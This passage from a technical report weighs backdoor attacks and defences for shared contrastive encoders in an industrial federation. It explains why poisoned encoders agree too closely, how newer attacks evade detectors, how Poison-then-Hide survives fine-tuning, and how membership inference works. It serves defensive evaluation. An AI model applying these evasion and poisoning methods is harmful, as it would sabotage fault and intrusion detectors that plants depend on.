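2. For each encoder, it adds up the cosine similarities between that encoder's embedding and all the others.
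3. It calculates the mean and the median of these sums and takes the larger as the threshold.
4. Every encoder at or above the threshold gains a point, and every encoder below it loses one.
5. It repeats the process for the remaining test inputs, rejects every encoder with a score above zero and averages the rest.

If $f_i(x)$ is the embedding that participant $i$'s encoder gives to test input $x$, the sum in step two is

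$$d_i(x) = \sum_{j \neq i} \text{sim}\big(f_i(x),\, f_j(x)\big)$$

Suppose plants A to D are honest and E is malicious. The invented numbers below show how similar the five embeddings of one test recording are to each other.

| Plant | A | B | C | D | E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 2.75 |
| B | 0.70 | – | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 2.67 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.62 | – | 0.55 | 0.75 | 2.52 |
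| D | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 | – | 0.74 | 2.51 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.74 | – | 3.07 |

The mean of the sums is 2.70 and the median is 2.67, so the threshold is 2.70. Plants A and E are above it and gain a point, and the other three lose one. Plant A has been wrongly flagged, which is why the coordinator needs more than one recording. If it flags E on nine recordings out of ten and A on four, E finishes with a score of 9 − 1 = 8 and A with 4 − 6 = −2. The coordinator then rejects E and averages the other four encoders.

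The method takes far less computation than training. With five encoders and 100 test recordings, the coordinator computes 500 embeddings and 1,000 similarities.

### Why the poisoned encoders agree too much

An attacker wants the encoder to move only inputs with the trigger towards the chosen class, but the encoder also learns a little from the rest of each poisoned input. When the attacker trains it to treat "pump recording plus hum" as "healthy pump", recordings without the hum also move slightly towards "healthy pump". Qian and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and found that a backdoor reduced the gap between the chosen class and the other classes even for clean images.

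If two attackers' encoders pull ordinary inputs towards the same place, their embeddings of any given input should become more alike. Qian and colleagues support this with a short proof. Let $\sigma$ be the similarity between an ordinary input and the reference example within each encoder, and assume that both encoders give the reference the same embedding, as their training encourages. The two encoders' embeddings of the ordinary input then have a similarity of at least $2\sigma^2 - 1$ (their result, simplified to the case where $\sigma$ is the same in both encoders). This minimum is 0.28 at $\sigma = 0.8$ and 0.62 at $\sigma = 0.9$. A higher $\sigma$ raises the minimum but does not guarantee that the actual similarity rises, so the argument still depends on the experiments.

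Each attacker also trains its encoder to match the clean shared one on ordinary inputs, which keeps the poisoned encoders similar to one another. Honest participants train on limited data with random alterations, so their encoders drift in different directions. Qian and colleagues plotted how 40 honest and ten poisoned encoders embedded one picture. The poisoned encoders' embeddings formed a tight cluster near the shared encoder's embedding, inside the region that the honest ones covered. The pattern appeared with both even and uneven data.

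Looking for outliers is therefore the wrong way to find poisoned encoders. For the same reason, uneven data, which hides an attacker from Krum, may help EmInspector by spreading the honest encoders further apart. But EmInspector does not need uneven data. With evenly divided CIFAR-10 data and 20% malicious participants, it reduced attack success from 91.42% to 12.09%.

### Honest participants that EmInspector rejects

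EmInspector's threshold is relative, so at least one encoder always reaches it, even when nobody is attacking. In a federation of five, it will normally flag one to three encoders for every test recording. Qian and colleagues measured how many participants EmInspector wrongly rejected on CIFAR-10.

| Malicious participants | Honest participants rejected | Malicious participants rejected |
|---|---|---|
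| None | 35% | – |
| 10% | 20% | 100% |
| 20% | 5% | 100% |
| 30% | 2.8% | 100% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% |

EmInspector makes the most mistakes when there is no attacker, which is presumably the normal state of a well-run consortium. With a simpler threshold based only on the mean, it did even worse, rejecting 60% of honest participants.

In the simulation, these mistakes lowered accuracy only slightly, from 71.06% to 70.64%. Losing a third of the participants may matter more in a consortium of five, where it means discarding one or two companies' work each round. Because the rule rejects the participants that agree most with the others, it would probably exclude the plants with the most typical machines and keep the unusual ones. That is better for rare faults than Krum's behaviour, but a company that has paid to take part may not accept being rejected, and a rejection does not show that it did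 anything wrong.

Raising EmInspector's cut-off from zero to 25 may be a simple improvement. With 100 test images, the honest participants it wrongly rejected always scored below 10 and real attackers always scored above 40, so the higher cut-off would have separated the two groups in those tests. A different attack might produce lower scores. Qian and colleagues suggest another adjustment for a coordinator that can estimate the number of attackers, though a consortium rarely can. Given an estimate that about 10% of participants were malicious, the method rejected every attacker and no honest participant.

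The test inputs are easier to obtain. Ten images were enough for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 50 were enough for STL-10. Pictures of traffic signs also worked for encoders trained on CIFAR-10, so the inputs do not have to match the participants' data closely. Random numbers in place of images worked only when 40% of participants were malicious. A pump federation could perhaps use public recordings of bearings, but the experiments covered only images.

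### Attackers who know about the check

A published defence has to work against attackers who have read about it. Qian and colleagues tried three ways such an attacker might make poisoned encoders agree less.

In one test, each attacker used a different reference picture, so the attackers no longer pulled inputs towards exactly the same point. In another, each attacker matched its encoder to a different clean model. EmInspector still held attack success on CIFAR-10 to about 15%, with either 20% or 30% of participants malicious. On STL-10 and CIFAR-100, the attacks did no better than chance.

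The last test assumed that attackers knew EmInspector measured cosine similarity and trained with a different measure to avoid it. This altered attack failed on CIFAR-10 even without EmInspector running, with a success rate under 19%, so the test shows little about the defence. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might do better with a new kind of training objective, though they expect one to be hard to design.

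These results are encouraging, but EmInspector's developers chose the attacks used to test it, and all three were variations on the attack that had led them to develop it.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A coordinator can also examine an encoder without comparing it with others, by searching for a trigger that would work on it. Finding one would be stronger evidence than an unusual score, because the coordinator could show the other members what activates the backdoor.

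Neural Cleanse looks for backdoors in classifiers. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign any input to that class. If one class needs a far smaller pattern than the others, the model probably has a backdoor. The method summarises this difference in an "anomaly index" and treats a value above 2 as evidence of a backdoor.

An encoder has no classes, so DECREE looks for a pattern that gives all inputs similar embeddings. The pattern should have to cover or change much of the image if the encoder is clean, but something close to the attacker's small square may be enough if it is poisoned. DECREE measures the pattern's size as a fraction of the largest possible change and flags the encoder if that fraction is below 0.1.

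Zhang and colleagues ran both methods on the coordinator's side against their BADFSS attack and excluded any encoder that either method flagged. Both methods had only a limited effect. They attribute this to BADFSS keeping the encoder's internal behaviour close to normal, which makes the similarity between inputs with the trigger less noticeable.

The test also gave the coordinator between 1% and 15% of the federation's training data for its search, whereas a real coordinator would have none of the plants' recordings. It would have to use public data or a few recordings of its own, and it would need labels to build a classifier for Neural Cleanse. For vibration data, it would also have to define a "small" trigger, since a faint hum lasting the whole recording is small in volume but not in length.

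### Three newer attacks

Papers on later attacks against federated contrastive encoders have also tested existing defences. *IPBA* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses triggers that are hard for people to see in an image. HPE and ADCA, both from 2026, are designed to make a backdoor last longer and to let several attackers cooperate.

Encoders poisoned with IPBA passed both trigger-reconstruction tests, Neural Cleanse and DECREE. Across six combinations of training data and downstream task, their Neural Cleanse anomaly index ranged from 0.98 to 1.37, below the limit of 2. Their DECREE measure ranged from 0.19 to 0.37, above the limit of 0.1. Wang and colleagues do not give scores for clean encoders alongside these, so their figures do not show whether different limits would have separated clean encoders from poisoned ones.

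The papers also report tests of the EmInspector defence. But in HPE's main comparison, "EmInspector" refers to Qian and colleagues' attack, and the test of the defence is in the appendix. The table gives attack success with CIFAR-10 as the training data.

| Defence | IPBA | HPE | ADCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.11% | 99.41% | 96.57% |
| Krum | 95.67% | 95.29% | Not tested |
| Trimmed mean | 90.45% | Not tested | Not tested |
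| FLTrust | Not tested | 98.29% | 93.14% |
| FoolsGold | 92.23% | 92.28% | Not tested |
| FLAME | 94.46% | 96.81% | 92.76% |
| FLARE | 93.29% | 96.68% | Not tested |
| EmInspector | 95.47% | 94.37% | 51.36% |

EmInspector worked best of the five defences that Wang and colleagues tried against ADCA. It reduced attack success to about 50% on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and to 45.36% on CIFAR-100, while the other four left it between 85% and 93%. Against IPBA and HPE, EmInspector did no better than the rules it was meant to replace. On STL-10, attack success was still 98.32% for IPBA and 92.16% for HPE.

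The size of the federation might explain part of the gap, but it cannot explain all of it. IPBA and HPE each used one attacker among five participants, so there was no second poisoned encoder for the first to resemble. ADCA used five attackers among 25. But EmInspector caught every attacker when 10% of Qian and colleagues' 25 participants were malicious, even though a typical round would have included only one. The newer attacks also train their encoders differently from the attack that EmInspector's inventors studied, and any of those differences could contribute to the gap.

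The papers report accuracy and attack success but not how often EmInspector rejected the attacker. It may have missed the poisoned encoder in nearly every round, or caught it often but still accepted it often enough for the attack to succeed. Wang and colleagues also do not report how many honest participants EmInspector rejected in the HPE tests. With only five participants, rejecting one or more honest ones would have raised the attacker's weight from 20% to at least 25%.

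IPBA, HPE and ADCA come largely from the same researchers at Yangzhou University, who share a co-author with BADFSS, so they are not three separate confirmations. The favourable results for EmInspector come from its inventors and the unfavourable ones from people promoting new attacks, and both groups had reasons to prefer the results they obtained. A consortium should not assume that EmInspector would stop a determined member, but it should not dismiss the method either. The evidence that the older rules fail is stronger, because both groups found this with different attacks and different numbers of participants.

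### Newer defences

The older rules can still work when the training data has labels. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, from July 2026, studies the MOON family of methods, which add a contrastive term to ordinary labelled training. In one of its tests, on small pictures of clothing, attack success was 92–98% with plain averaging. A version of Krum that keeps several models reduced this to 3–11%, FoolsGold to about 3%, and the paper's own defence, FedDAB, to 3–4%.

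Those figures are almost the reverse of what Qian and colleagues reported. A supplier could truthfully advertise that its "federated contrastive" system resists backdoors with Krum, yet Krum might give no protection to a buyer who trains on unlabelled recordings. The buyer should ask whether the supplier's tests used labels.

*SPMC* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers federated learning in general, argues that attackers can adapt to defences that apply fixed rules to each participant's behaviour in isolation. Its method estimates what each participant adds to the collaboration and reduces the influence of those who depart from the common pattern. This might not suit contrastive encoders, because poisoned ones can follow the common pattern more closely than honest ones.

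*Defending the Edge* proposes measuring several unrelated kinds of behaviour at once, because an attacker can train against any single measurement. A coordinator could, for example, check the size of each update, its direction and the agreement between embeddings. An attacker would then have to pass every check while still inserting a backdoor. But each extra check also increases the risk of rejecting an honest plant.

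The same paper warns that a backdoor can build up through a detector's rare mistakes. In the toy model used earlier, if a detector removed an attacker with a weight of 0.2 in nine rounds out of ten, the attacker's average weight would be 0.02. If honest training erased 5% of the backdoor each round, the backdoor's strength would settle at an average of about 0.29. If honest training erased only 0.5%, which is nearer to what the HPE tests suggest for Qian and colleagues' attack, the strength would settle at about 0.80. In IPBA's tests, when the attacker struck in only one round out of 16, the backdoor still worked 77.21% of the time on CIFAR-10.

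EmInspector makes too many mistakes for a coordinator to expel every participant it flags. If it rejected each honest plant at random in 35% of rounds, only about one plant in 75 would get through ten rounds without being expelled. A consortium can do better by adding up each company's scores over several months, which should distinguish an attacker that attacks in most rounds from a plant that was wrongly flagged once or twice. In Qian and colleagues' tests with 20% malicious participants, attackers averaged a score of 54 per round and honest participants averaged −21.

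## What damage could a poisoned encoder do in a plant?

If the coordinator misses the attack and releases an encoder with a backdoor, the plants' new detectors will still pass their acceptance tests and find worn bearings as well as before, because no test recording contains the hum that triggers the backdoor. The damage comes later, when the hum appears in a recording of a pump that is about to fail and the detector misses the fault. The harm depends on what the detector is used for and on what else at the plant would catch the mistake.

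### Wrong answers in three jobs

An encoder usually handles one kind of input, so vibration, network traffic and photographs of parts would normally need three encoders. The same kind of backdoor could affect any of them. The safeguards described here are common, but plants differ in which they have.

In fault diagnosis, the system labels a worn bearing with the hum "healthy", so nobody orders the repair. Many plants also have simple alarms that stop a pump when its vibration or temperature passes a fixed limit. These alarms do not use the encoder and would probably still work, but they act much later, so the plant loses the early warning the detector was meant to give. They may also fail if an intruder falsifies the readings of a sensor that feeds both systems. A passing technician might notice the noise or heat. Otherwise the operators find out when the pump stops, and they may treat the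 missed fault as ordinary, since every detector misses some.

An intrusion detector such as FeCo raises an alarm when a connection looks too different from benign traffic, and a backdoor would make the attacker's connections look benign. This is probably the easiest of the three backdoors to use, because attackers write their own traffic and can include the trigger without going near a sensor. The intruder still has to get past passwords, firewalls and whatever separates the office network from the machines. After that, the intrusion could go unnoticed unless a second detector that works from fixed rules raises the alarm or an analyst finds the connection in the logs, perhaps weeks later.

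If a camera system inspects castings for cracks, a backdoor could make it pass any cracked casting with a certain mark. Pressure tests and hand checks of random samples would catch some of these. But if one casting in 200 is both cracked and marked, and inspectors check one in 50 by hand, they will check such a casting about once in every 10,000 produced, so a customer may well find the problem first.

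A backdoor can also cause false alarms or report a fault in the wrong place, according to a study of power grids, *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026). A false alarm about a pump can cause an unnecessary shutdown, but mechanics discover the mistake when they open the pump. A wrong location is worse, because the repair crew goes to a healthy part of the grid while the real fault continues.

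### One encoder under many detectors

A poisoned single-task model gives wrong answers in one task, but a backdoor in a shared encoder can affect every detector built on it. If five companies each build three detectors, that is fifteen. Correct labels and honest training at the plant do not help, because the encoder already makes a worn pump with the trigger hum look like a healthy one. Jia and colleagues attribute BadEncoder's success to this effect.

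Not every detector inherits a working backdoor. A trigger that imitates a healthy pump is useless in a detector with no healthy-pump class. The backdoor can also fail when the encoder's training data and the detector's data have similar classes. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) tested BadEncoder on an encoder trained with STL-10 photographs, and the trigger worked only 0.2% of the time in a CIFAR-10 classifier built on that encoder.

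A poisoned shared encoder also takes more work to repair than a poisoned single-task model, which a company can replace on its own. The five companies would have to train a new encoder, then rebuild and retest all fifteen classifiers, because the old ones would not work with the new embeddings.

### A poisoned federation of aircraft engines

The most informative experiment on machine data used labels, so it was not contrastive. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) simulated four airlines, each with 50 engines, that shared a model of engine wear. The data came from NASA's C-MAPSS simulator, which runs virtual jet engines until they fail. The model used readings from 17 sensors over 30 operating cycles to estimate how many cycles an engine had left, and it issued a warning when the estimate fell to 30 or below.

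One malicious airline changed a single temperature reading in 30% of its examples and relabelled those engines as healthy, then trained normally. Under plain averaging, the altered reading acted as a trigger that hid an imminent failure 94.9% of the time. The average error on clean data was 16.86 cycles, compared with 16.59 without an attack. This difference was well within the variation between runs, so an airline that checked only ordinary accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

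Mitra and colleagues repeated the test with six airlines, and with engines that flew under six operating conditions instead of one. The table gives attack success, averaged over five runs. The coordinate median, which is related to the trimmed mean, takes the middle value of each weight.

| Federation | Plain averaging | Coordinate median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four airlines | 94.9% | 49.8% | 6.4% |
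| Six airlines | 45.8% | 11.6% | 3.4% |
| Four airlines, six operating conditions | 99.9% | 92.6% | 16.1% |

Adding two honest airlines halved the attacker's success, although results with six airlines varied widely from run to run. A consortium therefore gains some safety from each member it adds, but more complicated machines may cancel that gain.

The attacker changed only data and labels, so an intruder who could edit one airline's records could have done the same damage without controlling its training program. Similar data-only attacks on federated encoders trained without labels ranged from nearly harmless to 68% successful. False labels probably account for some of the difference.

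Krum did well here, as it has in other tests with labels, though it failed badly on encoders trained without them. But with no attacker, it raised the average error from 16.59 to 18.65 cycles. Airlines that trained alone averaged 17.92, so on these figures Krum removed the whole benefit of joining. Mitra and colleagues also warn that Krum would probably not stop an attacker who designed an update to get past it.

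One of their tests closely resembles the pump federation. The airlines shared an encoder, but each kept its own prediction layers, trained on its own data. The trigger worked 63.3% of the time at the honest airlines and 61.6% at the attacker's, so the private layers did not protect the honest airlines. Success at the honest airlines ranged from 14% to 100% between runs. It was lowest in a run where the best-scoring model came from round 11 of 50, apparently before the backdoor had built up. Adding Krum reduced the average to 2.8%.

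The trigger is the weakest part of the experiment. Mitra and colleagues chose the size of the false temperature reading because it worked in the simulation, but did not check it against readings from real engines.

### Power grids and network traffic

Jean and Kuniyilh's attack on a fault detector for power grids used contrastive learning, but all the data was in one place. They simulated voltage faults on a standard model of a local grid. The detector pairs an encoder for grid measurements with one for short written descriptions of the grid's condition, much as CLIP pairs images with captions. During training, a separate network learns the trigger, which is a small change to the measurements.

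In the reported experiment, the attack succeeded with 10% of the training data poisoned and became stronger as the share rose. Accuracy on clean data fell from 87% to 84%. The result shows that measurements from a physical system can carry a trigger into a contrastive encoder. It is much weaker evidence about the pump federation, because the written descriptions act as labels, the attacker interfered with the training itself, and 10% is far more data than someone could falsify through one pump.

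Most federated experiments on industrial traffic use labeled data. In *PenTiDef*, Phan, Nghi and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 participants training an intrusion detector, of whom two, four or eight were malicious. The traffic came from Edge-IIoTset, which covers industrial and household devices, and from CIC-IDS2018, a general benchmark. The attacks included flipped labels, enlarged updates and backdoors.

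| Participants' data | Score without a defence, all attacks | Score without a defence, backdoors only |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly divided | 0.56 to 0.77 | 0.59 to 0.69 |
| Uneven | 0.36 to 0.56 | 0.44 to 0.55 |

With PenTiDef, a defence that compares the models' internal responses, scores in the backdoor tests were between 0.92 and 0.97. Phan and colleagues do not name the measure in their tables, but these are overall scores, which do not show how often the trigger worked. A good backdoor leaves the overall score high, so 0.95 does not prove that PenTiDef removed it, and an undefended detector that scores 0.59 would fail any routine test. The attackers' share also made surprisingly little difference. On evenly divided Edge-IIoTset data, the undefended score under the backdoor was 0.59 with two, four and eight attackers.

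*A Stability-Enhanced Dynamic Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning for IIoT* (2024) reports that its defence reduced backdoor success to 3.46% on two labelled collections of device traffic, IoT-23 and WUSTL-IIOT. The defence groups participants with similar data before it checks for malicious updates. Grouping might suit a pump federation in which two plants run the same equipment and a third runs something else, but the third plant would be alone in its group, so the coordinator would have no similar updates to compare with that plant's.

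*SecureDyn-FL* (2026) uses N-BaIoT, a dataset of labelled traffic from connected devices. Between 10% and 50% of its 20 participants try to get one class of traffic classified as another. The lower end of that range is realistic for a consortium, but at 50% the honest members are no longer a majority.

### Does fine-tuning remove the backdoor?

A company with enough labelled recordings can fine-tune the whole encoder instead of freezing it, which works very well against older attacks. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* tested this on an STL-10 classifier built on an encoder poisoned with the BadEncoder attack. The trigger worked 99.8% of the time while the encoder stayed frozen. After a single pass of fine-tuning through the whole network, it worked 12.7% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Fine-tuning often improves accuracy too,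 so many companies would do it anyway.

An attacker can prepare for this, as Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, showed in November 2026. Their attack has three stages:

1. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of a clean encoder and searches for a trigger that works on those copies but not on the original.
2. It trains the encoder on the backdoor and on the victim's expected task together.
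3. It trains the encoder to stop responding to the trigger, which suppresses the backdoor without erasing it.

The victim then fine-tunes the encoder on clean data and unknowingly reactivates the backdoor. Full fine-tuning often reduced the success of earlier attacks to between 1% and 3%, while this attack reached up to 97%. In one test, where the attacker and the victim used different collections of aerial photographs, the trigger made the model label 87% of pictures of other places as "parking lot", compared with 18% for the best earlier attack of this kind. A consortium could test such an encoder with the right trigger before releasing it and still see nothing wrong.

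Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the entire encoder and has some labelled examples of the victim's task. A dishonest coordinator could meet both conditions, and so could someone who swaps the released file. One plant among five contributes only a fifth of the averaged encoder, and the other four plants' updates might well disrupt such a carefully balanced attack. Neither Poison-then-Hide nor the BadEncoder test involved federated updates, so neither shows how well a backdoor planted through them would survive fine-tuning.

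Many plants have too few labelled examples to clean a poisoned encoder by thorough fine-tuning, even if that worked. STL-10 supplies 5,000 labelled training images, whereas a plant may have a few dozen recordings of a particular fault. Adjusting millions of weights to fit so few examples can make a detector worse on new recordings, so engineers may prefer to freeze the encoder. The companies with the fewest labels, which have the most to gain from a shared encoder, are therefore the least able to clean it.

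### What retraining on new data keeps

Pumps wear, sensors drift and plants change their products, so an encoder trained in January may fit the plant's data badly by December. Operators can keep training it on new recordings, which researchers call continual learning. The encoder has to learn the new conditions without forgetting the old ones, and a method that preserves old knowledge may also preserve a backdoor.

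Training on clean data weakens ordinary backdoors. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) found that a backdoor planted once became weaker with every clean update. Backdoors from the original training usually lasted longer than those added in a later update, so a federation should be most careful about who takes part in the first training run. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024) tested three well-known attacks on an image classifier that learned a series of tasks from labelled data, and all three failed after two or three new tasks.

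They then designed backdoors to survive later training. In one version, the attacker controls the training of a single task and places the backdoor in the weights that matter most to that task, because training on later tasks tends to change them little. In one test, these weights changed by 0.05 on average over the following tasks, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen weights. With 5% of the first task's images poisoned, the trigger worked between 82% and 95% of the time across six continual learning methods. HPE, Wang and colleagues' attack on federated encoders, also relies on stable weights.

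In *Beyond Traditional Threats*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made federated backdoors last longer by training on many combinations of pieces of the trigger. Even 120 rounds after the attack ended, its success rate on traffic-sign images was still more than 50% above the baseline.

Many continual learning methods also store some old examples and mix them into each update so that the model does not forget rare faults. Suppose a plant keeps 500 old recordings, five of which contain the hum, and adds 500 new ones to each monthly update. The hum then appears in 0.5% of the training recordings every month, even if the attacker left a year ago. Without the stored recordings, it would not appear in training again. Tim and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems*, argue that contrastive training makes this worse because each repeat pulls the hum's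 embedding back towards those of healthy pumps. They propose checking stored examples before reusing them and occasionally resetting part of the model. They ran no experiments, so both the danger and the remedies are hypotheses.

In a federation, only the plant that holds a store of recordings can check it. If the companies find a backdoor, it is safer to discard the encoder, exclude the suspect member and its recordings, and train again from new random weights.

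### From CIFAR-10 to a pump

A search of research papers found no attack on federated contrastive learning that used industrial data. HPE's five datasets all consist of images, as do those in the earlier experiments on backdoors in federated contrastive encoders. Any claim about damage in a plant is therefore an inference from results on image datasets such as CIFAR-10. Surveys such as Tim and Kuniyilh's list suppressed alarms, physical damage and safety incidents as possible consequences, but these are predictions, not reported cases.

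The inference may be too pessimistic. In most of the image experiments, the program adds exactly the same trigger to every picture. A hum has to pass through a particular pump, sensor and mounting, so it may reach a detector at another plant in a different form from the one the encoder learned. Someone also has to produce the hum while the bearing is failing, and the pump's simple alarms may still stop the machine in time. A plant that can fully fine-tune the encoder has some further protection, at least against attackers who have not planned for it.

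It may also be too optimistic. A faint hum among 2,048 vibration readings is much harder to notice than a white square in the corner of a photograph. In a small consortium, each member takes part in every round and contributes a large share of the average. Plants also have few recordings of rare faults to test with. If a plant has only 20, a drop in accuracy of five percentage points is one extra mistake, which few people would take for sabotage. A plant that finds a detector useful may also run it for years without replacing the encoder.

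In the aircraft-engine experiment, which used labelled data, a single false temperature reading was enough to act as a trigger, so triggers are probably not limited to images. It is still unknown whether an attacker could make such a trigger work in a federation that trains on unlabelled sensor data. Testing this should not take many resources, because public collections of bearing recordings exist, the BAGEL objective is published, and Mitra and colleagues ran all their experiments in about eight hours of computing.

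## What do updates and encoders reveal about a participant's data?

The pump recordings stay at the plants, but the plants share the encoders trained on them. Training changes an encoder's weights in ways that depend on the recordings, so anyone who receives the encoder can try to infer information about the recordings from it. Membership inference means working out whether a particular recording was in the training data. Gradient inversion means reconstructing recordings from an update. Experiments show that membership inference works on contrastive encoders, but it is unclear whether gradient inversion does.

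### What a firm has to lose

| What a firm wants to keep private | Where it could show up |
|---|---|
| Production volumes | Energy readings, running hours, the number of recordings a plant reports |
| Recipes | Temperatures, pressures and flows over the course of a batch |
| Defect rates | Inspection photographs, averages for each fault class |
| Network layout | Records of which controllers connect to each other |
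| Workers' data | Camera images, login times, traffic from one person's computer |

The table lists what the data contains, such as the energy readings that Liu and colleagues discuss in their review of industrial uses. Because the main experiments used photographs and public data tables, it does not show what attackers have extracted.

Some information leaks without an attack. Under FedAvg, each plant reports how many recordings it trained on, and this count sets the weight of its update. If a gateway records only while a pump is running, and the plant reports 20,000 recordings in January and 26,000 in March, the coordinator can guess that running time rose by 30%. Giving every plant equal weight removes the need to report a count.

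Membership in the training data can be sensitive too. An attacker with a photograph of a worker might learn that the federation trained on it, and therefore that the person works at a member's site. But membership inference requires a copy of the record, so it cannot recover a recipe the attacker doesn't already have.

### Three observers

| Observer | What it receives | Whose data it learns about |
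|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Every plant's encoder in every round, unless secure aggregation hides them | One named plant |
| Another participant | The averaged encoder in every round | The other participants as a group |
| Outsider | Embeddings of inputs it submits to the finished encoder | The federation as a whole |

A participant can learn more by subtracting its own contribution from the averaged encoder. Suppose two companies' encoders count equally in the average, and one parameter of the averaged encoder is 0.24. If the first company sent 0.30, the second must have sent 0.18. By repeating this for every parameter, the first company recovers its partner's whole encoder and sees as much as the coordinator does. In a federation of five, subtraction gives a company only the average of the other four encoders, but four colluding companies could recover the fifth's.

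### How similar copies identify a training record

Contrastive training uses altered copies of each training recording, so the encoder usually gives those copies more similar embeddings than it gives altered copies of a recording it was not trained on. The gap is largest when the encoder is overfitted, meaning it fits its training data much better than new data.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *EncoderMI*, used this gap to attack encoders that the attacker can only query:

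1. The attacker gathers its own data and trains a substitute encoder on half of it.
2. It makes ten altered copies of each record and computes the cosine similarity between every pair of embeddings, which gives 45 numbers per record.
3. It trains a classifier to tell from these numbers whether a record was in the substitute encoder's training data.
4. It makes ten copies of the record it is interested in, gets their embeddings from the real encoder and gives the 45 similarities to the classifier.

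A simpler version compares the average similarity with a threshold. The invented numbers below use three copies of each recording, and so three pairs.

| Recording | Copies 1 and 2 | Copies 1 and 3 | Copies 2 and 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Unseen, from a pump with varying load | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Unseen, from a very steady pump | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

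With a threshold of 0.88, the attacker gets the first two right but wrongly concludes that the third was in the training data. A steady vibration changes little when the program shuffles its segments, so its copies are similar whether or not the encoder was trained on it. Such errors may be common with industrial data.

In tests on CIFAR-10, the full attack was right 91.4% of the time when the attacker knew the type of training data, the encoder's architecture and the training method, and 86.2% of the time when the attacker knew none of these. Guessing would be right half the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, accuracy ranged from 88.7% to 96.5%.

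The conditions favoured the attacker, because each encoder trained on only 10,000 images for 1,600 epochs. Larger training sets leaked less. Stopping training earlier also reduced leakage, but made the downstream classifiers less accurate.

The attack was 66% to 75% accurate on OpenAI's CLIP, but this result is hard to interpret. OpenAI had not published the training data, so Liu, Jia and colleagues used web images that were likely to be in it. For images that were certainly not in it, they joined pairs of pictures together. Two crops of a joined picture can show entirely different things, so their embeddings might differ for reasons unrelated to whether the picture was in the training data.

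A plant can reduce the risk from outsiders by releasing only its detector's output and keeping the embeddings private. When Liu, Jia and colleagues tried to infer the encoder's training data from a downstream classifier's confidence scores, accuracy was only 47% to 55%.

Better encoders may leak more about their training data. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks*, studied three successive versions of MoCo and found that more advanced versions produced more useful embeddings but also revealed more about membership. They also introduced an attack that estimates how the lengths of embeddings are distributed and uses the result to judge whether a record was in the training data. An embedding of (3, 4), for example, has a length of 5. The attack matched or beat earlier ones in many of their tests, with fewer queries and less background knowledge. Rescaling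 every embedding to length 1 before release should remove this signal, but it would not stop EncoderMI, because cosine similarity does not depend on length.

### Membership inference by a participant

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Information Leakage in Federated Contrastive Learning*, tested attacks by a dishonest participant. The attacker cannot change how the coordinator combines updates or see how other participants train. It receives the shared encoder and has some data similar to the federation's. It also needs some known training records for comparison, and can use its own.

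They used MoCo on three sets of small images, with uneven data, and tried three ways of attacking the encoder without disturbing training:

- The similarity attack works much like EncoderMI, but gives the classifier only the three highest similarities for each record.
- The internal attack treats the encoder as if it were a classifier and looks at how confident its predictions are. On CIFAR-10, the highest predicted probability averaged 68.1% for training images and 18.1% for others.
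- The combined attack uses the similarity, the contrastive loss and the highest predicted probability.

| Training data | Accuracy, similarity attack | Training images it found | Best accuracy, combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.2% | 96.4% | 95.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 90.5% | 92.4% | 86.4% |

The combined attack was most useful early in training. At round 100, it was more accurate than the other methods, which were right only about 60% of the time.

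The attacker can also alter the encoder. In one version, it trains the finished encoder to do worse on the record in question. The loss rises more slowly if the record was in the training data, and this test was more than 80% accurate with a well-chosen threshold. In another version, the attacker uploads the degraded encoder during training. If an honest participant holds the record, its training helps bring the loss back down, which the attacker can observe. Chen and colleagues show loss curves for this version but do not report its accuracy.

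The study shows that averaging does not prevent membership leakage. Its percentages probably overstate the risk in an ordinary federation, because Chen and colleagues trained the starting model for 500 rounds before the experiment so that the encoder would overfit sooner. They also do not report how many participants there were, so the results are hard to apply to a consortium of five.

Accuracy can also mislead when few of the tested records were in the training data. The reported CIFAR-10 figures imply that the similarity attack wrongly flagged about 11% of unseen images. Suppose a rival tests 10,000 recordings, of which 100 were in the training data. At the same rates, the attack would correctly flag about 94 and wrongly flag about 1,070, so only about one flagged recording in twelve would be a real match. Chen and colleagues do not report how many training images the attack finds when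 false alarms are rare.

### What the coordinator can learn by comparing plants

In *FedMIA*, Zhu, Li and colleagues measured how well a curious coordinator that sees every update can tell whether a plant trained on a certain recording. The coordinator calculates how training on that recording would change the model, then measures how closely each plant's update points in the direction of that change. The other plants probably do not have the recording, so their similarities show what to expect from a plant that did not train on it.

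Suppose the similarities for the other plants average 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the target plant's is 0.020, two standard deviations above average. If the similarities follow a bell curve, only about 2% of plants without the recording would score that high. A single score is weak evidence, so FedMIA averages the scores over many rounds.

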